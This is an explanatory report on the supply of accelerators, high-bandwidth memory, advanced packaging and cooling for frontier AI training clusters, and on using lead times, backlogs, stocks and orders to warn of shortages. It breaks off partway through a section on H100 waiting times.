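# Monitoring the supply of accelerators, memory and cooling for frontier AI training

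## What a large training cluster needs and who supplies it

A training cluster is a large group of connected computers on which a developer trains an AI model. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The biggest clusters hold a hundred thousand accelerators or more, and each accelerator needs memory, cooling, electricity and floor space. For some of these inputs, two or three firms supply nearly the whole world. A shortage at any of these firms can delay a cluster for months, so developers, investors and governments try to predict shortages from what they can learn about delivery times, stocks, prices and orders. Most of that information is held by firms that have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

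### From silicon wafer to data hall

NVIDIA leads the accelerator market. It designs its products but contracts out every stage of making them, so one of its accelerators is a convenient example to follow through the supply chain.

The order goes first to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry prints circuits on silicon wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea among the company's foundries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced chips. AI firms share that capacity with makers of phones and personal computers. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, which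 left them room to outbid other customers. That room is shrinking as nearly every major accelerator family moves to a single TSMC process, N3, in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of N3 capacity in 2027.

A logic die needs memory close by. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies placed beside the logic die to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only companies that make HBM. They also dominate ordinary DRAM, where Samsung led in the second quarter of 2026, followed by SK Hynix at 26% and Micron at 25%, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026). HBM has become the most expensive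 part of the accelerator. Its share of component cost rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM on one base. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. The HBM must be on hand before this step begins. TSMC does nearly all of this work for high-end accelerators but does not disclose its capacity, so outside estimates vary, even within Epoch AI. One of its analyses has the four big designers using over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, while its explorer gives roughly 80–85% after TSMC's expansion that year.

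Two other packaging firms, Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), are adding capacity for NVIDIA. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will make interposers for TSMC from 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The interposer sits on a package substrate, a small circuit board made by another group of suppliers. Ibiden of Japan, Unimicron and Kinsus of Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea all have supply agreements with NVIDIA. Testing the finished package takes more machine time with each generation. Blackwell, which makes up most of NVIDIA's recent shipments, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper.

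Contract manufacturers do the final assembly into boards, servers and racks. NVIDIA gives Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as examples. A rack full of accelerators can draw more than 200 kilowatts, and air no longer carries the heat away fast enough. A few years ago, data centres planned for 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack. Operators now usually cool the chips by running liquid through plates mounted on them. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, by Schulz and Ye, describes the arrangement at Equinix, a data-centre operator. One closed loop of liquid runs from the building's chiller to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), and another runs from the CDU to the servers. The CDU contains pumps, filters and a heat exchanger, which transfers heat between the loops without mixing the liquids. At the rack, a manifold divides the flow among the servers. A hose from the loop ends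 in a quick disconnect, a coupling that lets staff attach or remove equipment without spilling coolant.

Makers of coolant distribution units (CDUs) include Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Delta Electronics, and makers of quick disconnects include Stäubli, Parker Hannifin and CPC. Cooling has more suppliers than memory or packaging, but it is harder to monitor because no single company's order book covers the whole system. The server maker specifies temperature and pressure, the operator builds the loops, and the customer buys the hardware and coordinates between them.

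Finally, a cluster needs a data hall. In its quarterly filing of August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said that using its products requires land, power, "shell" (the empty building) and capital, and that expanding sites and energy supply takes multiple years. The company has begun to guarantee leases so that halls get built. One such agreement covers nine data centres on a campus in Ohio, and NVIDIA expects the first to enter service in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.

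### Why one missing part holds up the rest

Economists call goods complements when each is useful only together with the others. The parts of a cluster are complements of a strict kind, because the design of the accelerator fixes the proportions. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell product, combines two logic dies with 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM. Suppose a developer's suppliers can deliver L logic dies, M gigabytes of HBM, enough packaging for P accelerators and enough cooled and powered rack space for R. The number of working accelerators is then

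N = min(L/2, M/288, P, R).

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 288 GB of memory each needs 28.8 million GB, or 800,000 HBM stacks at eight per accelerator. If the memory makers deliver 23 million GB and every other supplier delivers in full, about 80,000 accelerators can run. The logic dies for the other 20,000 sit in storage, and buying more dies does not increase the number that can run. Clusters of this size are already on order. NVIDIA (2025) announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The number of accelerators is a poor guide to memory demand because memory per accelerator varies. 100,000 of NVIDIA's older H200s, at 141 GB each, would need 14.1 million GB, less than half as much as the same number of 288 GB accelerators.

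A cluster can't start until its last necessary part arrives, so the latest delivery sets the start date. If ten deliveries each have an independent 95% chance of arriving on schedule, the chance that all ten do is only about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). Real delays are not independent, since one earthquake in Taiwan could hold up several parts at once, so the true figure depends on how closely the risks are correlated. The calculation still shows why a buyer should expect delays even when each supplier is quite reliable. NVIDIA tells its shareholders that, because some of its products go into complex data-centre projects, a shortage of any one component has had wider effects on its revenue.

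When some components are short, a developer can still begin training on the part of the cluster that is ready, or use an older accelerator that needs less memory. Both choices provide less computing power, and neither lets surplus logic dies substitute for missing memory.

### Why new supply comes slowly

Shortages of this kind matter more because suppliers cannot expand in a few weeks. The first reason is that plants take years to build. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* gives a rule of thumb that it takes a quarter of a year to make a chip and five years to take a chip factory from concept to volume production. Packaging plants go up faster but can still take more than two years. Amkor broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expects production to begin in early 2028, according to Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona chip operations to $7B* (2025). For memory, IntuitionLabs (2026)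 lists a first SK Hynix cleanroom at Yongin in South Korea for February 2027, with the company's other large projects following in 2028 and 2029.

Recent expansion plans are due to add capacity between early 2028 and mid-2029. When NVIDIA announced a round of supplier agreements in October 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Capacity is the constraint." Ibiden's additional substrate capacity is due to begin arriving in the first quarter of 2028, and Unimicron's is due to reach its full level in mid-2028. The packaging capacity SPIL is adding under a second round of agreements, announced in November, should be available by mid-2029, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). These dates are targets, and building projects more often finish late than early.

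A finished fab building still needs chipmaking equipment, and the equipment makers have backlogs too. Delivery used to take three to six months and now reportedly takes up to eight. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC reportedly placed this year's equipment orders at existing prices, without its usual bargaining for discounts, apparently because it cared more about getting the tools on time.

The customer must then approve the product, a step called qualification, which can keep existing capacity off the market. Lapedus wrote in *High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Is Sold Out. So What's Next?* that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their HBM for 2024 and most of 2025, while Samsung was producing HBM that had not yet passed certification. Adding up the three firms' output would therefore have overstated the supply that accelerator makers could use. NVIDIA has since certified three suppliers of HBM4,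 the newest generation, for its Rubin accelerators, according to a reference in techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026). Qualification can still be slow, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) attributes delays in approving HBM4 to changes in its data connections.

The usefulness of a shortage warning depends on how early it comes. With two months' warning, a buyer can reschedule deliveries or construction crews. With a year or more, the buyer can pay a supplier to reserve capacity. Building a new chip factory in time would take several years' warning, which few indicators provide. Large buyers have responded by committing money early. NVIDIA's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. They had reached $390 billion by late October, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's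 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Such contracts secure supply for one buyer and can leave less for those who notice the shortage later.

### Mapping, monitoring and forecasting

People who write about chip supply often use these three words interchangeably. Mapping establishes who supplies whom, and where. The list of foundries, memory makers and assemblers in NVIDIA's annual report is a small map. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* is a large one that aims to identify dependencies and vulnerabilities across countries. A map can show that the world has three HBM makers, but not whether they are running short this month.

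Monitoring means measuring the same quantity repeatedly, in the same way, so that changes are noticeable. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce tracks each supplier's output, the ratio of supply to demand, and average prices. Consistent repetition matters more than the accuracy of any single reading, because an estimate that is always 10% too high can still be used to detect a fall.

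In late 2026, the South Korean brokerage KB Securities said that Samsung and SK Hynix had less than ten days' worth of memory inventories in the third quarter, and that available memory could "effectively run out" in 2027 (Kim, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*, 2026). The inventory figure is a measurement, though outsiders cannot easily check it. The forecast depends on further assumptions about spending plans and factory output, and it is loose enough that almost any tight year would seem to confirm it. KB Securities was also arguing that shares in both companies were undervalued, which is a reason to read its forecast with some care.

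Low stocks make a shortage more likely but don't determine how long it will last. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, expects the imbalance in memory to persist beyond 2027 in key segments, and Epoch AI expects the bottleneck in HBM to continue through 2027. These forecasts agree, but scoring them would require numerical definitions of "key segments" and "bottleneck".

### Who the observers are and what they can see

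Buyers have the most direct view of supply, but each sees only its own orders. A company that orders accelerators or memory knows what delivery date the supplier quoted, whether the goods came on that date, and how much of the order the supplier agreed to fill. Even NVIDIA, which is both a buyer and a seller in the supply chain, has to estimate how much of its revenue comes from customers who buy through intermediaries. NVIDIA says the factors that can lead it to misjudge demand include stocks held by distributors and other partners, and announced purchases that never become firm orders.

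Market-research firms such as TrendForce, IDC and TechInsights sell broader market estimates based on company disclosures and information from their contacts. Only subscribers can see the detailed figures, and readers can rarely trace how an analyst reached a number. These firms are often the only published source for packaging capacity and HBM market shares.

Governments can demand answers from companies, which analysts cannot. Competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have asked NVIDIA about its GPU sales and how it allocates supply. They ask in order to police competition, and the answers do not normally become public statistics. Governments also share information through a forum that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set up in 2023 and describes on its *Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network* page.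 The OECD's *Speaking the same chip language* (2024) reports that officials from 38 economies take part and that one of the network's three lines of work is to map dependencies and bottlenecks. The OECD built a database of the world's wafer-making capacity for the network, using commercial datasets and desk research rather than mandatory company filings.

Independent researchers work from public information. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI infers the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's published revenue, packaging capacity from analysts' year-end figures, and HBM supply from company disclosures and Counterpoint Research's estimates of market share. Anyone can inspect its work, which is not true of a subscription report, but it covers only the chip package and not servers, cooling or power. It also shares sources with the other observers. When a government database and an independent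 estimate both draw on the same commercial figures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one analyst's mistake can appear in both.

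## How lead times, stocks and orders give warning

Observers differ in what they can see, but most work with the same few quantities: how much customers have ordered, how much the supplier ships, how much stock each side holds and how long deliveries take. Simple arithmetic connects these quantities, so an observer who knows a supplier's order book and rate of output can estimate a delay before any customer experiences it.

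### Backlog, output and waiting time

The basic relation is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which items pass through it, multiplied by the average time each one spends there. For a supplier that fills orders in turn, it follows that

lead time = backlog / output.

Suppose customers are waiting for 120,000 units and the factory ships 10,000 a week. A customer who orders today waits 12 weeks. If orders normally arrive at 10,000 a week, the backlog stays level. If orders then rise to 20,000 a week for six weeks while output stays the same, the backlog grows by 10,000 a week to 180,000, and the wait for a new order grows to 18 weeks.

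Delivery records show this surge very late. The factory must first deliver the 120,000 units it already owed, so for 12 weeks every delivery still arrives after a 12-week wait. The first order to take 18 weeks arrives in week 24, 18 weeks after the surge ended. The backlog therefore gives earlier warning than an average of realised lead times.

Few outsiders can see a backlog, but some industries publish a ratio that shows whether it is growing. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) uses the book-to-bill ratio for chipmaking equipment, which divides the three-month average of bookings by the three-month average of shipments. A ratio above 1 means suppliers are taking orders faster than they fill them. In the example above, orders ran at twice the rate of output, but the ratio would peak at about 1.5 because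 the three-month average mixes six weeks of surge with seven normal weeks.

Little's law is a theorem about averages. The usual proofs assume that the process runs forever, but *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves versions for the finite periods that managers deal with. A forecast made with the law also depends on future output. If a new production line raised output to 15,000 a week, the factory would clear the 180,000 units in 12 weeks instead of the quoted 18.

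The same arithmetic works inside a factory, with work in process (unfinished goods) in place of the backlog. Baudin (2011) points out in *Lead times, work sampling, and Little's Law* that measuring a six-week lead time by tracking parts through the plant takes at least six weeks. Counting the unfinished goods and dividing by the rate of output gives a rough answer the same day.

### Why waits rise steeply near full capacity

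A factory can have long queues even when its capacity exceeds average demand, because orders arrive unevenly and machines break down. Kingman's equation, from queueing theory, gives the approximate waiting time as the product of three factors. Do, Li and Pan (2024), in *Forecasting Automotive Supply Chain Shortfalls with Heterogeneous Time Series*, a study at the carmaker Ford, write it as

W = V × U × T,

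where V measures how irregular arrivals and processing times are, U depends on utilisation (the share of capacity in use) and T is the average processing time. For a single workstation, U equals u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. At 80% utilisation U is 4, at 90% it is 9, and at 95% it is 19.

A factory running closer to full capacity takes longer to recover from a breakdown. If a factory at 80% utilisation loses one week of production, it falls behind by 0.8 weeks' worth of capacity and has 0.2 to spare each week, so it catches up in four weeks. At 95%, it falls behind by 0.95 and has only 0.05 to spare each week, so it needs 19 weeks, during which another breakdown may well occur.

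A rise in utilisation from 90% to 95% takes less than 6% more orders but roughly doubles the wait, so someone tracking only order volume would see nothing alarming. Utilisation is a useful early-warning indicator, but calculating it requires a capacity figure, which TSMC does not disclose for its advanced packaging. The equation also assumes that orders stay below capacity on average. Once they exceed it, the queue keeps growing until customers give up or the supplier expands.

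### Late deliveries matter more than the average

The builder of a cluster has to wait for the last necessary part, so an average lead time is of limited use. One supplier might deliver every order after 20 weeks, while another delivers four in five orders after 15 weeks and the rest after 40. Both average 20 weeks, but a buyer who plans for 20 weeks would receive a fifth of its orders from the second supplier 20 weeks late.

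Real order records also show long tails like this. Terwiesch and colleagues collected 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The delivery times fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most orders arrive fairly soon and a minority take far longer. An earlier machine-learning study of chip factories predicted a single lead time for each job, but *Probabilistic Models for Manufacturing Lead Times* (2022) predicts a whole distribution, which a buyer needs to plan for the tail.

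Unlikely delays matter more when a system needs several parts. If three parts each have a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date and their delays are independent, the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

A shared cause of delay can raise or lower the chance that all three parts arrive on time, depending on whether the 90% estimate for each part already includes it. Suppose that an event such as a port closure holds up all three parts one time in twenty. If the 90% includes that risk, the chance that all three arrive on time is 81%, compared with 73% if delays were independent, because more of the delays coincide. The chance that all three are late rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty. But if the buyer estimated the 90% from years without such events, the port closure is an additional risk, and the chance that all three arrive on time falls to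 69%.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that the lead times of successive orders to the same supplier had a correlation of about 0.17. They attribute this to congestion in the supplier's queue, where one late order tends to be followed by another. The correlation is modest, but a buyer who treats a supplier's orders as independent will underestimate the risk of several late deliveries in a row.

### Orders that have not arrived yet

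An average lead time calculated only from delivered orders is too low, because it leaves out the slowest orders, which are still open. The error is largest early in a shortage, when few of the long waits have ended. Statisticians call an open order a censored observation. The buyer knows that an order placed 18 weeks ago will take more than 18 weeks, but not how much more.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data, and medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Its standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. For orders, it estimates S(t), the share that take longer than t weeks, as

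S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every delivery time up to t,

where d is the number of orders delivered at exactly that age and n is the number known to have been open just before it.

Suppose a buyer has placed ten orders. Five arrived, after 10, 12, 12, 16 and 20 weeks. The other five are still open after 8, 11, 14, 18 and 22 weeks.

| Weeks since order | Known to be open just before | Delivered | Estimated share still undelivered |
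|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 89% × 5/7 = 63% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 63% × 3/4 = 48% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 48% × 1/2 = 24% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance that an order arrives within 16 weeks is 52%. Counting only the five delivered orders, four of which arrived in that time, would give 80%. The Kaplan-Meier method includes each open, or censored, order for as long as the buyer has observed it, then drops it from the calculation. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains that treating censored cases as finished makes durations look too short, and that leaving them out discards the time they are known to have lasted. With only ten orders the estimate is rough, and its last line is based on only two.

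The method assumes that the reason an order drops out of the record is unrelated to how long the order would have taken. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025), which applies survival analysis to orders on financial exchanges, makes the same assumption for orders that traders cancel. The assumption is reasonable for orders that are still open on the day the buyer checks, but doubtful for cancelled chip orders. If a buyer orders the same part from two suppliers and cancels the slower order, a long wait is removed from the record and the estimated lead time comes out too short.

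One buyer may also have too few orders to estimate a reliable curve, and competitors are unlikely to share their order records. *Private and Collaborative Kaplan-Meier Estimators* (2023) covers how several parties can estimate a joint curve while each keeps its records private. Buyers of accelerators or memory could in principle use such a method if they first agreed on what counts as the order date and whether a partial shipment counts as a delivery.

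No statistical method can make quoted lead times reliable once a supplier puts its customers on allocation. Little's law gives a customer's wait when the supplier works through a queue, but under allocation the wait depends mostly on the customer's contract and its importance to the supplier. One customer may receive parts in weeks while another can't get a date at all. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports a warning from the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods". In such a market, a published quote of 40 weeks can stay at 40 while the shortage gets worse. The share of each order that the supplier agrees to fill is a better measure, but usually only the supplier and that customer know it.

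### What stocks can show

Days of inventory equals stock on hand divided by average daily use. A buyer with 60,000 units who uses 3,000 a day has 20 days of inventory. The result depends on which period's use is counted, because if use is about to double, the same stock will last only 10 days. Outsiders can estimate days of inventory from company accounts by dividing the value of inventory by the daily cost of goods sold, but accounts come out quarterly and the inventory total often combines raw materials, work in process and finished goods.

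Whether 20 days is low depends on how much stock the buyer needs as protection against surprises. The usual formula for this safety stock is

safety stock = z × √(L × s² + D² × r²),

where D is average weekly use, s is the standard deviation of weekly use, L is the average lead time in weeks and r is the standard deviation of the lead time. The factor z sets the level of protection, and a z of 1.645 covers demand during the lead time in 95% of cases.

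A buyer that uses an average of 10,000 units a week, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and faces a lead time of exactly 12 weeks needs about 11,400 units of safety stock, a little over a week's use. If the lead time still averages 12 weeks but has a standard deviation of three weeks, the buyer needs about 50,600 units, or five weeks' use. Erratic deliveries alone therefore give a careful buyer reason to hold more than four times as much safety stock. This calculation assumes that demand and lead times vary independently and follow a normal distribution. In a shortage both tend to rise together, so the true requirement is higher.

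Stocks can be high in either a glut or a shortage, and the two can be told apart by who holds the stock and whether prices are rising or falling. Growing stocks at suppliers, along with falling orders and prices, indicate a glut. Buyers are hoarding if their stocks grow while suppliers have little left and prices rise. Stocks of one part may also build up because another is missing, as when logic dies are stored until high-bandwidth memory arrives. Low stocks don't always mean a shortage, since companies sometimes run them down to free up cash.

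Hoarding can lead to a glut even when production does not increase. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers, describes how Motorola ran short of mobile phones in the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993. Expecting another shortage, its distributors ordered far too many phones towards the end of 1994. Motorola reported record fourth-quarter earnings in January 1995, and its shares fell almost 10% once investors realised that dealers had too much stock. Anyone who had treated the orders as a measure of consumer demand would have predicted a shortage just as the glut began.

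### Order inflation and the bullwhip effect

Orders can grow faster than consumption even if nobody hoards. Suppose buyers together use 10,000 units a week and wait 12 weeks for delivery. They need 120,000 units on order at any time. If the wait rises to 18 weeks, they need 180,000, so they order an extra 60,000 without using any more. If the supplier makes 10,000 a week, the extra orders add another six weeks to its backlog, which gives buyers a reason to order 60,000 more. In practice buyers adjust only partly and the supplier eventually starts to ration, but a brief surge can still set off a long rise in lead times.

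Operations researchers use the term "bullwhip effect" when orders vary more than sales and the variation grows at each step up the supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) shows that this can arise even when every company behaves rationally. The paper starts from an ideal case in which each buyer reorders only what it has just sold, then relaxes the conditions one at a time. It identifies four causes: buyers update their forecasts from recent demand, inflate orders when they expect rationing, order in batches, and stock up when prices are low.

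To analyse forecast updating, Lee and colleagues assume that high demand in one period tends to carry over into the next, with a correlation of p between 0 and 1. Dividing the variance of orders in their result by the variance of demand gives

1 + 2p(1 − p^(v+1))(1 − p^(v+2)) / (1 − p),

where v is the lead time in periods. With p at 0.7, orders have 1.7 times the variance of demand when the lead time is zero and 5.6 times when it is 12 periods. A buyer who sees sales rise has to forecast further ahead when deliveries take longer, and so reacts more strongly to the same news.

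Lee and colleagues model a supplier that rations limited output in proportion to each buyer's order. If supply covers half of all orders, a buyer who needs 100 units has reason to order 200. If every buyer does this, each still receives 50, and orders total twice the real demand. Lee and colleagues conclude that such order data can have little or even negative value for planning. They add that buyers inflate their orders only when demand is rising, which is also when an observer most needs reliable data.

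According to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, computer makers who expected a DRAM shortage in the 1980s placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Orders rose sharply without any rise in consumption.

Early orders can be unreliable. Terwiesch and colleagues studied a chipmaker that gave equipment suppliers non-binding forecasts two years or more ahead and usually committed only three to six months before delivery. Just 53.2% of the forecast orders became firm. Deliberate inflation probably doesn't explain all of the rest, because the records run into the chip industry's 2001 downturn, when a chipmaker would have had good reason to cancel.

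Their study also found that suppliers delivered later after a buyer had cancelled many orders, especially when the industry was busy, and that the buyer cancelled more often with suppliers that had been late. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* estimates from one supplier's behaviour that the supplier considered a cancellation about twice as costly as a delay, which made it cautious about starting work on forecast orders. Part of a quoted lead time may therefore reflect distrust of the customer, and two customers can face different lead times for the same machine.

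Simulations indicate how swings in demand can grow as orders pass through several companies. *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) models a chain with a distributor, an assembly firm, a foundry and a wafer supplier, with lead times of 2, 4, 12 and 8 weeks respectively. In one run, the variance of the wafer supplier's own orders was 838 times that of final demand. Cutting the foundry's lead time from 12 weeks to 8 reduced this ratio to about 90. When Arief replaced the artificial demand with five years of real chip-industry sales, amplification under the same ordering rule rose from 429 to 66,076.

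Numbers of that size are useful for comparing lead times, but not for predicting what a wafer supplier would order. A variance ratio of 66,076 means orders swing about 257 times as widely as final demand, and real companies smooth their orders long before swings get that wide. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a review of the field, includes an example with a variance ratio of 7.68 and describes amplification of this sort as fairly common. Arief's model also gives every supplier unlimited capacity, so it leaves out rationing, the cause of order inflation that matters most in a shortage.

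Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix began asking customers to identify the final user and show that they really needed the quantities ordered, according to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. Data-centre developers also have an incentive to request more electricity than they need. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* notes that applications for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year. The article argues that applying early and for too much is rational when waiting could mean losing access, and that the total is a poor forecast of demand.

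Lee and colleagues recommend allocating scarce goods by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, and limiting how much buyers can change their orders. Under one common contract, a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and then has to buy. These orders are better evidence of demand than orders a customer can cancel for free, so an observer should give them more weight.

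### Prices, trade, revenue and commitments

Orders and quotes are least reliable in a shortage, so observers also use indicators that companies have less reason or ability to distort. The table gives the usual timing of each.

| Indicator | Leads or lags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spot price rising above contract price | Tends to lead the next contract price | Spot markets are small and attract speculation |
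| Customs data | Lag orders by roughly the lead time | One product code can cover very different goods |
| Suppliers' monthly revenue | Moves with shipments and lags orders | Combines price and volume |
| Purchase commitments | Lead deliveries by months or years | Often published only quarterly, without detail by part |
| Surveys of delivery times | Move with delays already under way | Cover manufacturing as a whole |

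The gap between spot and contract prices widens when buyers need more than their contracts provide and buy the rest on the open market. It is a useful warning of shortages in standard DRAM, which traders buy and sell freely. Advanced packaging capacity, one of the most important bottlenecks, has no comparable spot market, so the measure is unavailable there.

Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, which makes it one of the fastest official figures on chip production. But it can mislead in a shortage, because a factory that is already full cannot ship more when demand rises. Flat revenue can therefore reflect either weak demand or a severe shortage. Customs data have the same limitation because they record shipments rather than demand.

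Purchase commitments are more informative than ordinary orders because breaking them is expensive. Memory makers now seek binding contracts of up to five years with prepayment of about 25–30%, according to a Citi analyst cited in Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The article also reports that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of supply under multi-year contracts. Large commitments show that buyers expect supply to be tight, but they do not prove that consumption has grown.

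Some indices track supply problems across the whole economy. The Institute for Supply Management in the United States asks purchasing managers each month whether deliveries are slower, unchanged or faster. Its index adds the percentage reporting slower deliveries to half the percentage reporting no change. A reading above 50 means deliveries are slowing on balance. If 30% report slower deliveries and 60% report no change, the index is 60. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index combines such surveys with shipping and air-freight costs. Both indices would rise during a pandemic or after a canal was blocked, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could leave them almost unchanged because only a handful of companies buy it.

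### How accurate warning models are

Several recent studies combine such measures into forecasts using statistics or machine learning. Do and colleagues report the most detailed results. They predict when a part will arrive too late for its scheduled use at a Ford plant. Their data contain more than 500,000 time series from 2021 to 2023, each tracking one part from one supplier to one plant. The model uses 21 daily measures from each 28-day period, including stock on hand, goods in transit, quantities promised and the number of days the supplier is behind. About a quarter of the series ended without a shortfall, and the model treats these as censored.

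Do and colleagues tested the model at five North American plants in 20 rounds between August 2023 and January 2024. In each round, they trained it on the data available up to that week and compared its forecasts with what happened 28 days later, allowing a margin of seven days. Between 85% and 95% of its alarms were correct, and it detected 81–90% of the shortfalls. An earlier model that did not account for differences between plants, suppliers and parts did much worse, detecting only 21% and 30% of shortfalls at two of the plants.

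These results are impressive, but there are some reservations. Shortfalls made up 19–31% of the scored cases, so the model was predicting a fairly common event. The scoring also omits some outcomes, such as a shortfall correctly forecast for day 12, which counts as neither a success nor an error under the paper's definitions. And the model depends on internal records that no outsider has. Four weeks' notice may be enough for a car plant to change its schedule, but it is too short for reserving memory capacity, which takes a year or more.

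*Enhancing supply chain security with automated machine learning* (2024) predicts which materials will go on backorder, meaning that customers have to wait because stock has run out. Its methods reach accuracies from 89% to nearly 100%, with stock levels and lead times among the most important inputs. These scores are hard to interpret because accuracy is a weak measure for rare events. If 2% of materials go on backorder, a model that never gives a warning is 98% accurate. By contrast, Terwiesch and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether a forecast order would become firm or be cancelled in just over 70% of cases, a moderate improvement on the 53% achieved by always guessing "firm".

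Better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions, and few studies check whether they do. *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation* (2026) predicts delivery times for prefabricated pipe sections and outperforms the alternatives on every error measure, but it does not test whether its predictions would save a shipyard money. A complicated model is not always necessary either. For chip sales, *Human Vs. Machines* (2024) reports smaller errors for a standard seasonal model than for the forecasts of the industry's statistics body. None of these studies tests a warning of an industry-wide shortage, which the builder of a training cluster would want most.

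### False alarms

Even a good indicator gives many false alarms when shortages are rare. Suppose shortages occur in 10% of quarters, and an indicator gives an alarm in 80% of those quarters and in 20% of normal ones. In 100 quarters, it detects 8 of the 10 shortages and gives false alarms in 18 of the 90 normal quarters. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or about 31%, are right.

An alarm still triples the estimated probability of a shortage, from 10% to 31%. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only 2 of the 74 quarters without one contain a shortage. At 31%, a precaution that would fully prevent the loss is worth taking if the loss would be more than about 3.25 times the precaution's cost. A developer with a half-built data hall might easily meet that condition, while a company that can postpone its purchase might not.

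Requiring two indicators to agree reduces false alarms. If the second indicator has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, a joint alarm is right 64% of the time, but the pair detects only 64% of shortages, compared with 80% for one indicator alone. Independent errors are hard to find in practice. Inflated orders lengthen quoted lead times, raise the book-to-bill ratio and push up spot prices at once, so all three indicators can give the same false alarm.

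The calculation also shows why a model's record in one setting may not hold in another. At one of the Ford plants, shortfalls made up 28% of cases, and 85% of the alarms were right. With the same error rates but shortfalls in only 5% of cases, about 44% of the alarms would be right.

For industry-wide shortages, the error rates are uncertain. A record of 100 quarters covers 25 years, during which the chip industry changes greatly, and in this example it contains only ten shortages. If an indicator detected eight of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

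## The shortage of accelerators and advanced packaging since 2023

In August 2023 a shortage of GPUs seemed to be holding back AI development, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read survey of supply and demand. The H100 was NVIDIA's leading accelerator at the time. Over the next three years, analysts published many estimates of buyers' waiting times and TSMC's packaging capacity. Later events show how reliable those estimates were for an outsider.

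### How long buyers waited for an H100

The longest reported waits date from late 2023. Omdia, a market-research firm, put the lead time for servers containing H100s at 36 to 52 weeks in the quarter that ended that October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*). In early 2024, analysts at the bank UBS told clients that the wait had fallen to three or four months (Tom's Hardware, *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*). Terence Liao, who ran Dell's business in Taiwan, soon gave an even shorter figure (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*).

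| Period | Reported wait | Origin of the figure |
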